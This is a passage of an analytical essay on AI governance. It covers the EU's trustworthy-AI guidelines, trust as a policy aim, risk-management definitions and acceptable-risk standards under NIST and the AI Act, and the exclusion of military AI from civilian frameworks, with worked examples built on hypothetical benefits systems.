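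Metzinger called this ethics washing, and he accused politicians as well as companies of staging debates about ethics to avoid legislation. In an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), he said philosophers were receiving friendly offers from Huawei, Google and other companies that wanted them for this purpose. The mathematician Olle Häggström agreed with the charge, but he wasn't a neutral observer. He acknowledges in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he had worked with Metzinger on passages omitted from the final version of the guidelines.

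The guidelines also had defenders inside the group. Andrea Renda called them extremely ambitious in a Forbes article, which Currier (2019) partly reproduces in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a large pilot would test the principles in practice, whereas earlier documents had only listed them. Smuha makes the stronger point that the group recommended binding rules soon afterwards. Even Metzinger, who was not proud of the compromise, considered it the best text on the subject in the world.

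Some of the record supports the charge. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines, and Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, benefited from the pause. But the recommendations came out in June 2019, and industry pressure doesn't explain every cut. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes independent of humans or conscious. It was cut to a footnote after two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed.

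Two of the group's ethicists were still dissatisfied in 2020, when they wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission's new white paper on AI showed it had failed to listen to its own experts. Yet parts of the deleted list later became law. The AI Act bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. It contains no rule on autonomous weapons because it excludes purely military systems. National security is the responsibility of member states, so lobbying is not the obvious explanation for that exclusion.

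### Why policymakers want trust

Official documents often give an economic reason why a government should want people to trust AI, rather than just wanting AI that works and obeys the law. The Commission's 2020 white paper describes trustworthiness as a prerequisite for the uptake of digital technology, and in its 2019 text the OECD hopes to make it a "competitive parameter" in the global marketplace.

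A 2022 commentary in *AI & Society* criticised this reasoning after surveying more than 100 publications, mostly academic articles and government papers. Machine learning needs a great deal of data, which people supply by using services they trust. The commentary argues that policymakers and scholars have therefore come to treat trust as a raw material. It cites the Nordic Council of Ministers, which in 2017 called public trust "perhaps the most important resource" in Nordic societies. It also cites a World Economic Forum report from the same year, which suggested that whether people were comfortable with AI might "already be moot". In this view, governments should remove doubt about AI, and whether a system deserves that doubt is secondary.

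The sample was selective, as the commentary acknowledges, so it can't show how common this attitude is. But the danger is real, because a ministry that measures success by uptake can meet its goal while its systems get worse. Distrust can also do harm, for instance when patients refuse a well-tested diagnostic tool. Bareis mentions such harms but adds that distrust can be healthy, because wary citizens notice bad systems and empty rhetoric. The aim should be for people to trust what deserves it, and a campaign to raise trust in general doesn't help them judge what does.

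Bareis thinks the debate has concentrated too much on technical properties, and he proposes four dimensions for judging trustworthy AI. First, users deal with an AI system as a "quasi-other", something a little like another person. Second, a network of people and companies, from programmers to platform owners, stands behind the system. Third, governments decide between competing values and try to make up for what users cannot check. Fourth, stories about AI in advertising, politics and the press affect what people expect of it. When a patient asks a chatbot for medical advice, for example, she responds to its friendly tone, and several companies she has never heard of determine what it tells her. A regulator decides how much accuracy to give up for clearer explanations, and advertisements have already told her what to expect. Testing the chatbot's accuracy would cover little of this. Assessors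 can use the scheme to decide what to examine, but it includes no method for weighing a good result on one dimension against a bad result on another.

### What vagueness gains and costs

Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), at George Washington University in the US, doubt that a better definition would end the confusion. Their paper, *The epistemologies of trust*, grew out of discussions among the heads of the university's institutes. They argue that people define trustworthy AI differently because they have different worldviews and different ideas of what counts as knowing that something deserves trust. They call trust a "boundary object", Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's 1989 term for a concept that several groups can share while each adapts it to its own work.

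*The epistemologies of trust* describes four worldviews. The welfare-fraud software of the previous section shows how they differ:

- People with the technocratic view treat trust as a matter of measurement, and would want the software's error rates.
- On the relational view, trust grows out of dealings between people. Joubin, according to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), extends this to dealings between people and AI applications. Amugongo (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, reaches a similar position from African communitarian philosophy and would involve communities throughout a system's life. Claimants would then have a say before the agency bought anything.
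- Critics of power would ask who gains when an agency urges poor people to trust it.
- Pragmatists want everyday checks, such as a caseworker comparing each flag with the file.

The paper recommends pluralism, which means considering all four and admitting that they conflict. Its categories come from scholars at one university, so they are a proposal about how people disagree, not a survey of actual disagreements.

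If trust is a boundary object, its vagueness has advantages. A statistician and a human-rights lawyer can sit on the same committee without first agreeing on what trust is. The UN General Assembly could adopt its 2024 resolution without a vote, and campaigners gained an official word to use against governments that fall short of it.

But this kind of cooperation is safe only while everyone knows that the others mean something different. Lasser-Chere and colleagues, two of whom work for the software company Redpanda, use the term "counterfeit boundary object" for a word that each group wrongly believes the others understand as it does. Suppose a vendor certifies the fraud software as trustworthy, meaning accurate and secure. The minister then tells parliament that it is trustworthy, meaning fair and open to challenge. Neither has lied, but nobody has arranged for claimants to challenge a flag.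 Diplomats who negotiate a text usually know how far apart their readings are, but a claimant who sees "trustworthy AI" on the agency's website may reasonably assume that somebody has checked whether the software treats people like her fairly.

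## Risk management and acceptable risk

Agencies and vendors usually check AI systems for possible harm through risk management. Engineers, insurers and hospital safety officers used this procedure for decades before governments applied it to AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from them.

### Definitions of risk

ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation applying the standard. A vendor that mainly wants to win contracts and avoid lawsuits might therefore count a claimant's missed rent as a risk only if she is likely to sue.

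NIST's framework defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, including those for individuals, communities and the environment as well as for the organisation. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same formula but restricts it to harm, defining risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm.

Neither text specifies how to combine likelihood and severity. One common method is to multiply them, so that a one-in-ten chance of harming 50 people counts as five expected victims. Many organisations instead score each from 1 to 5 and look up the result on a coloured grid. The two methods tend to rank everyday harms similarly but can rank rare disasters very differently.

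### NIST's four functions

System A, a hypothetical benefits system, is far more accurate than the fraud software discussed earlier. It handles a million claimants a year and wrongly cuts the benefits of 1,000 of them, or 1 in 1,000. NIST's framework divides the agency's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

The agency governs by naming the officials who answer for System A and deciding how much risk it will tolerate, and it continues this work while it maps, measures and manages. It maps by recording what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, which should let it decide whether to go ahead at all. To measure the risk, it might have caseworkers review 10,000 randomly chosen decisions. If they find ten wrongful cuts, the best estimate is 1,000 a year, with a plausible range of about 480 to 1,840. The agency then manages the risk by deciding, based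 on the estimate, whether to reduce it, transfer it (for instance by making the vendor pay compensation), avoid it by dropping the system, or accept it. Afterwards it measures again, because claimants, benefit rules and software all change.

NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is tolerable. One agency could decide that 1,000 wrongful cuts are too many and another that they are acceptable in exchange for faster payments, and both would have followed NIST's procedure. When severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, the framework does advise organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage the risk sufficiently, but following it is voluntary.

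### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act classifies AI systems, except purely military ones, mainly by their use. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, because legislators judged their risks unacceptable. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and risk management. Some high-risk systems are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Others fall under Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart*, 2025). System A falls under Annex III because it decides about public benefits.

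Below the high-risk tier, most duties concern transparency. For example, a company must tell people that they are talking to a chatbot or that a realistic video is artificial. Companies have hardly any new duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

Legislators did this first sorting by whole category, so the maker of a benefits system usually can't escape the rules by calculating that its own product is safe. Listed systems are excepted if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that uses this exception must still document its assessment and register the system, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

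### The duty to reach acceptable risk

For high-risk systems, Article 9 makes risk management a legal duty of the provider, which is whoever develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. In the version that the European Commission publishes, which includes the 2026 amendments, the provider must:

1. identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
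2. estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate any further risks that show up in data collected after the system is on the market;
4. adopt suitable measures against the risks it has identified.

The measures must leave a level of risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and finally inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that will use the system. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, and continue the whole process for as long as the system is in use.

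Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, wrongful benefit cuts do more damage when the benefits office has too few staff to hear appeals, but the provider can do little about staffing, so this risk falls outside the article. Article 27 fills part of this gap by requiring public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems listed in Annex III.

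### Systemic risk

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for the largest general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations to train it.

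A systemic risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is wide enough to include both a pandemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help and discrimination by thousands of companies that have built hiring tools on one biased model. The EU's term "systemic risk" can therefore include existential risk, but it is broader.

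Providers of these models must evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Unlike Article 9, the article that sets out these duties does not require providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, partly makes up for this. Companies that sign its safety chapter must set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, including tiers based on what a model can do. For instance, a company can test whether its model gives useful help with a biological weapon without having to estimate how likely anyone is to build one.

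### The postponement

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the Digital Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. The start date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

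This is a reasonable explanation, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But at System A's error rate, about 1,330 claimants would wrongly lose benefits during the 16-month delay. Nobody can say how many of these errors Article 9 would have prevented, and data-protection and administrative law still apply.

The EU's systemic risk duties for the largest models have applied since August 2025, more than two years before its rules for welfare software take effect. This order doesn't mean that the EU considers present-day harm less urgent, because the Act's first prohibitions, which mostly concern present-day harm, took effect even earlier, and the Omnibus added more. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the new bans start on 2 December 2026 and cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material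 or intimate images of people without their explicit consent.

### Two systems with the same expected number of victims

System B, also invented, is a very capable general-purpose model. Each year it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that kills a billion people. Multiplying that chance by the number of deaths gives 1,000 expected victims a year, the same as for System A. Dying is much worse than losing benefits, so an assessor should give System B's victims more weight. The totals for the two systems also differ in how well anybody can know them.

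The agency can check System A's figure against its records. If it reviews 100,000 decisions instead of 10,000 and finds 100 wrongful cuts, the plausible range narrows to between about 810 and 1,220 wrongful cuts a year. After a software update, it can review another batch to see whether the number fell. The records are imperfect because reviewers may miss a wrongful cut, and a claimant who gives up without appealing may leave no sign of the error. Better reviews can reduce both problems.

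No such records exist for System B. An assessor might split the disaster into three steps: a terrorist obtains the model, the model gives him decisive help, and every later safeguard fails. If she gives each step a 1 in 100 chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, her estimate for the whole disaster is one in a million. But if each guess is five times too low, that estimate is 125 times too low. An error by a factor of 100 is therefore easy to make, so the expected number of victims could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000.

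Waiting doesn't settle the matter either. If the true chance of a disaster were 1 in 10,000 a year, ten years would pass without one 99.9 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance was lower than that would take about 30,000 years without a disaster, with the system and the world unchanged.

Suppose the assessor considers 10, 1,000 and 100,000 expected victims equally plausible for System B. The average is 33,670, so allowing for error in either direction makes System B look almost 34 times worse than System A. If she uses the coloured grid instead, System A might score 15 (5 for likelihood × 3 for severity) and System B only 5 (1 × 5). The grid's highest severity score may stand for "several deaths", in which case a billion deaths count no more than ten. System B can therefore come out as equal to System A, far worse or much less serious, depending on the method, which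 the definitions leave open. No method can settle the ethical question of whether stakes this high justify acting on so small a probability.

Risk management is still useful for System B. Its developer can look for ways a disaster might happen, test the safeguards against each of them, and decide in advance which test results would stop a release. NIST also tells organisations to document risks that they cannot measure. But the developer cannot honestly enter "1,000 expected victims" in a risk register as though the figure were as reliable as System A's.

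### Rights and averages

An exact count of the people harmed can still leave out an injustice in how the harm is distributed. Suppose all 1,000 people whose benefits System A wrongly cuts belong to an ethnic minority with 20,000 claimants. Each claimant from that minority then has a 1-in-20 chance of wrongly losing their income, and everyone else has none. The total is still 1,000, so a register that records only the total would not show the difference. A court applying discrimination law would not accept the low overall rate as an excuse.

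Article 9 of the AI Act lists fundamental rights alongside health and safety among the things a system can put at risk. The provider is therefore supposed to estimate how likely and how severe a violation would be, as it would for an injury. The 2019 EU guidelines were stricter. They treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so nobody may balance them against other interests. The Act's outright prohibitions come closer to this view, because a company can't defend social scoring by pointing to its benefits.

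There is a good argument for some balancing. If human caseworkers wrongly cut the benefits of 3 claimants in 1,000, an agency that scrapped System A out of respect for claimants' rights would wrong 3,000 people a year instead of 1,000. Although no system can guarantee that every decision is correct, an agency can guarantee that it treats groups equally, gives reasons and corrects errors quickly. It therefore makes sense to treat these as fixed conditions and weigh probabilities only for the errors that remain.

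### How much reduction is enough

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that this standard is unworkable, because a provider can always add one more precaution and the proposal gave it no principle for deciding when to stop.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino take their evidence from medical devices, for which EU law already used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers take costs into account. The standard's European version then required them to reduce risks without "room for economic considerations". Certifiers were unsure where manufacturers could stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document. Certifiers now accept "state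 of the art" precautions as evidence that a manufacturer has done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think that in practice this means little more than current good practice in the industry, a standard that companies can lower. They mention that Google announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. The medical evidence comes largely from an industry paper and consultants' advice, so it shows that the rule confused people but not that it made devices more dangerous.

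Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have lawmakers require reasonable precautions. In common-law countries, courts deciding whether somebody was negligent consider how likely and how severe the harm was, how burdensome the precaution would be, and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest a British standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", rather than a simple balance of costs and benefits. It excuses people only from precautions whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

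System A illustrates how much these standards differ. Suppose a wrongful cut causes €3,000 of harm on average. For €4.5 million a year, the provider could have the software compare every proposed cut with tax records, which would prevent 900 of the 1,000 wrongful cuts at a cost of €5,000 per cut prevented. For another €40 million, it could run a second, independently built model and block every cut on which the two models disagree. That would prevent 50 of the remaining 100 wrongful cuts, at €800,000 per cut prevented.

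| Standard | Compare with tax records (€5,000 per wrongful cut prevented) | Run a second model (€800,000 per wrongful cut prevented) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple balance of costs and benefits | Not required | Not required |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Required | Not required |
| As far as possible, ignoring cost | Required | Required |

The middle standard gives the most sensible result here, but it depends on someone choosing the €3,000 figure, and a provider that wants to save money could choose a low one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this objection seriously, and also concede that "as far as possible" has some symbolic force against commercial self-interest. They answer that regulators and affected groups should help decide what is acceptable, and that providers should resolve doubts in favour of caution.

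Lawmakers followed them only in part. The final Article 9 replaces "as far as possible" with the European Parliament's wording, "in as far as technically feasible", and limits the duty to foreseeable risks and "appropriate and targeted" measures. The Parliament had also wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final text omits "reasonably" from that phrase and does not mention outside stakeholders, the cost of precautions or the benefits of a system. On a literal reading, System A's provider would have to pay for the second model, since it is technically feasible. A court could avoid that result by relying on another paragraph of Article 9, which calls for an "appropriate balance" in how providers implement their measures. A later article, *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, concludes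 that the Act needs further guidance to keep its proportional safeguards effective as technology changes.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice it will mostly be the provider, because most providers of Annex III systems may assess their own compliance. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that in 2000 the Commission itself called judging the acceptable level of risk for society "an eminently political responsibility".

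*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) argues that the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Its criticism centres on who judges whether a risk is acceptable. The 2021 proposal prohibited practices with unacceptable risks and allowed a high-risk system to be sold once its remaining risks were acceptable. An assessment of whether the system met the requirements was supposed to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". A system would therefore count as trustworthy when experts, usually the developer's own, had found its risks acceptable. But citizens may judge the same risks differently, and they often cannot refuse to deal with a public agency that uses the system.

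Laux and colleagues also doubt that the Act can produce the public trust it was meant to encourage. Studies find that people who trust institutions tend to accept technological risks, but they don't establish which attitude causes the other. If trust comes first, people will accept AI's risks only if they already trust the Act and those who enforce it. If acceptance comes first, trust will depend on how AI turns out in practice and on what people think of the technology in general, and a certificate can't settle either in advance.

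A literature review on what creates trust in public-sector AI narrowed 541 papers from two databases to 71. Only nine of the empirical studies directly addressed citizens' trust in institutions that use AI, and none had EU citizens as participants, so the results are weak evidence of how EU citizens will respond to the EU AI Act. One British study found that people first considered whether a policy's aim was good and whether data science added anything to older methods, and weighed the risks only if they were satisfied on both points. A provider following Article 9 of the Act, by contrast, starts with the risks and takes the system's purpose as given.

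Affected people should have a say in what risk is acceptable, but an opinion poll would not be an adequate replacement for the experts' judgement. Some limits should hold even when a majority would accept the risk. In another study that Laux and colleagues reviewed, people considered it worse for an algorithm to miss a future offender than to wrongly label somebody an offender. Many criminal-justice systems deliberately take the opposite view because they put protecting innocent people first.

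Laux and colleagues are right about who decides which risks are acceptable. They noted that the proposed AI Act defined roles for providers, users and distributors but none for the people about whom an AI system makes decisions. The Act as passed in 2024 defines 68 terms but still has none for these people. Laux and colleagues are less convincing when they complain that the Act treats trustworthiness as something a system either has or lacks. A system must pass an assessment before sale, but Article 9 also requires continuous review and the use of data from later monitoring.

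Other scholars read the Act similarly but viewed it more favourably. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, agreed that the proposal made trustworthiness "fundamentally about risk management". They welcomed this because companies could no longer satisfy critics with high-level principles and would have to take specific measures or risk large fines. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* defends certification as a division of labour. A claimant can't inspect System A herself, so she relies on a mark of conformity, and regulators oversee the process behind it. This works only if the regulators check, and the slow creation of national authorities was one reason for the postponement.

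Technical standards will also influence which risks count as acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe the committees that write them as mostly industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Civil-society groups often lack the money and the eligibility to take part. The Commission has asked the standards bodies to involve these groups and to obtain expertise in fundamental rights, but the request does not fund their participation.

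### Ethical considerations under new headings

The vocabulary of risk has also spread to the documents that developers write about their own models. In 2019 a group of researchers that included Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru proposed the "model card", a short document that accompanies an AI model and describes its intended uses, performance and limits. A section on "ethical considerations" covered sensitive data, effects on human life, risks and harms, mitigations, and especially problematic uses. The researchers acknowledged that ethical analysis doesn't always produce a precise solution, but considered the process worthwhile.

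Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, propose replacing this heading with two others. "Trustworthiness" would cover characteristics common to the EU, OECD and NIST lists, such as fairness and privacy. "Risk environment and risk management" would cover the five old topics. They argue that the field of trustworthy AI has matured since 2019, and that trust is critical to the adoption of new technology and to the success of businesses that use these models. ModelCard.ai partly funded the paper.

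A developer who used the new card would still answer all the old questions, along with some useful new ones, such as how people can contest a decision and who is liable for harm. This is an improvement in practice, but the new heading may lead her to ask how to make the model acceptable rather than whether to build it, as with the hiring tool that a compliance officer lists as a managed risk. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord reinforce this framing when they write that risk management can keep the balance of trade-offs "net positive", which suggests that a large enough benefit can make up for any harm. They have not tested whether the headings change what developers write, so the effect of the framing remains a guess.

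Their version keeps one instruction from 2019, which would suit System B well. Developers should try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how large it would be. If they can't determine this, they should write that they considered the risks but that these "remained unknown".

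## Military AI outside the civilian frameworks

The AI Act leaves out purely military AI. The Council of Europe's convention, the UN General Assembly's resolution on trustworthy AI and the UN's new scientific panel on AI are also civilian frameworks with roughly the same exclusion. Diplomats discuss military AI under a different label, "responsible" military AI, and have so far produced only voluntary commitments.

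### The exclusion clauses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor (Article 2(3), 2024 wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). According to Agence Europe, a number of member states had wanted this exemption, and they included it in their common negotiating position in November 2022.

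The Council of Europe's treaty excludes "matters relating to national defence". The drafters took this phrase from the organisation's founding statute of 1949, as the Council of Europe (2024) explains in its commentary. A separate clause lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, doubts that anybody can enforce a treaty with so many caveats. Her doubt is reasonable for the national security clause, since each government will mostly judge for itself what its security requires.

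The preamble of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems as including only those "in the non-military domain". The resolution also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human-rights law, but that paragraph omits the three adjectives. A lawyer could therefore argue that the paragraph also covers targeting software, though the governments that adopted the resolution almost certainly didn't intend that.

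Governments tightened the same exclusion of military AI while negotiating the mandate of the UN's scientific panel, which has 40 members and reports once a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only described an earlier UN agreement on digital policy as non-military. The third revision added that the resolution "does not touch" military AI. The fourth draft, dated 17 July 2025, extended the exclusion to everything the panel does and to the annual conference where it presents its report. The final resolution of 26 August, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept that wording almost unchanged. The panel therefore cannot assess software that militaries use to rank people as possible targets, although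 it can assess software that ranks benefit claimants by likely fraud.

### Do the reasons hold up?

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military AI from the Act. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of the member states, and public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

The first reason is legally sound for armies and intelligence services but weaker for the companies that supply them. Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that when a government pursues national security by imposing duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches, EU rules apply and the EU's Court of Justice can review what the government has done. The EU also sets conditions on military AI that it funds. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund bars spending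 on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over the choice of targets and the attack. Attaching a condition to a grant is much easier than regulating 27 armies, but it shows that EU law can address military AI.

The Council of Europe's reason for excluding national defence from its AI convention has a similar weakness. Its statute has excluded defence since 1949, yet its human-rights court has judged the conduct of soldiers, including British troops in occupied Iraq. The statute made the exclusion convenient for the convention's drafters, and may have made it legally safer, but it hasn't completely prevented the organisation's other treaties from applying in war.

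The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to attacks that AI helps to plan. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. These rules address a commander's decision to attack, but they do not require a software company to measure its product's error rate, keep logs or show its tests to a regulator, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. The closest equivalent is in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. The US and Israel have not joined the protocol, and states that carry out reviews rarely publish them.

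States also disagree about which existing law applies. India (2025) told the General Assembly's First Committee that it accepts humanitarian law in armed conflict but not obligations under human-rights law. The campaign group Privacy International takes the opposite view in *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026), and argues that states should not use "defence" as a blanket justification for avoiding regulation. The disagreement matters because human-rights law would give more protection to someone whose phone data an army collects and analyses for months before any attack.

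The UN texts do not say why they exclude military AI, but the likely reason is consensus, since including it would have made resolution 78/265 much harder to adopt without a vote. The General Assembly can decide by majority, so its members chose to seek consensus and accepted the exclusion to get it. The exclusion did not bring consensus on the scientific panel. The US and Paraguay voted against the panel's 40 members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Inquirer reports that the American delegate said the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. That objection would apply whether or not the panel covered military AI.

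### One product, two customers

Suppose a company sells software that recognises faces in camera footage, which police use to look for suspects and an army uses to look for enemy fighters. Recital 24 of the AI Act covers this case fairly clearly. If the company markets the software for both purposes, it must make the software comply with the Act. If it builds the software for the army and a police force adopts it later, the police force must make sure that it complies. If it builds the software for the police and the army adopts it, with or without modifications, the army's use is exempt, as it is in the other two cases.

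Soldiers may still benefit from the testing and documentation when the company sells one product to both customers. But those tests would measure how well it recognises faces in police footage, which is weak evidence of how well it would work on a drone's view of a crowd in a war zone. The company could also avoid the overlap by developing a separate, exclusively military edition, in which case the Act would cover only the civilian one.

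Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes experts who worry about the boundary between military and civilian AI. One of them, Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University, says that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. The Act does not use that term, but Recital 24 does address systems with both purposes, although a recital only guides interpretation. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) warns defence officials that the boundary is porous and that civilian rules will shape the market from which armies buy. Both concerns are probably justified, since armies now build on commercial models. For example, ChatBIT, a language model for the Chinese military, is a version of Meta's Llama.

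### "Responsible" military AI

The US government, which proposed resolution 78/265, also wrote the main early text on military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It launched the declaration in February 2023 and revised it that November. The declaration is not binding, but states that endorse it agree that they should, among other things, test military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, keep the ability to switch off a system that does not work as intended, and train personnel not to over-rely on its output. By October 2024, 54 countries supported it, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024).

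"Trustworthy" officially describes a system, while "responsible" describes how a state uses one. The term "responsible" therefore avoids some of the philosophical objections to trusting machines, but it also lets a state keep any system that it promises to use carefully. The two terms overlap in UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which defines responsible military AI as including "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that complies with international law. The resolution expressly excludes civilian AI, just as resolution 78/265 excludes military AI, and neither lists requirements that an inspector could check. In June 2026, UN officials preparing a meeting on military AI still listed the meaning of "responsibility" among the questions for discussion.

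The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of conferences called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to develop the idea. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, both the US and China endorsed a call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", including the US but not China. The third conference took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and only 35 of the 80 states represented signed its recommendations, as Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports. Neither the US nor China was among them. (Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Chinese newspaper that counted 85 countries.)

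The recommendations in A Coruña were modest. States should assess risks before deploying a system, document how they reach decisions so that someone can be held to account, and ensure that national policy complies with international law. The Chinese newspaper attributed the American refusal to fear that "binding international rules" would cost the US its technological lead. This can't be the whole explanation, because the recommendations were voluntary and China refused too. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, told the conference that the principle that a human must trigger every weapon is outdated, even for conventional systems. He wanted rules that assign responsibility along the whole chain of command. Such rules would help an investigator after a mistaken strike, but they would no longer rely on one particular person to prevent it.

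### Resolution 80/58 and the Geneva exchanges

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the US voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The US had voted for the previous year's resolution (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

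In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said that it would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI, and that the resolution risked leading to "centralized control" over the technology and over American soldiers. The resolution's main practical step, however, was a three-day meeting. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, states would exchange views informally and the office would write a factual summary. UN treaties often begin with such meetings, but the US could have refused to join any treaty that came out of this one.

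UN members met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI, and the US did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first UN gathering on the subject. Participants considered proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Privacy International wanted states to stop using AI in the use of force, including in decision-support systems, until they have agreed on rules and have effective safeguards. Russia rejected any binding measure. The only point of broad agreement was that more consultations would be useful.

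Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, though they expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. Armies had been using AI in targeting for years by 2025, but Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, judged that many of that year's discussions were still about terminology and identifying concerns.

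### Decision-support systems in Gaza and Iran

A military decision-support system combines data such as drone footage, intercepted calls and phone locations, searches for patterns that resemble known targets, and proposes targets or courses of action. An officer decides what to do with each proposal, which distinguishes the system from an autonomous weapon. The treaty talks on autonomous weapons mostly don't cover decision-support systems.

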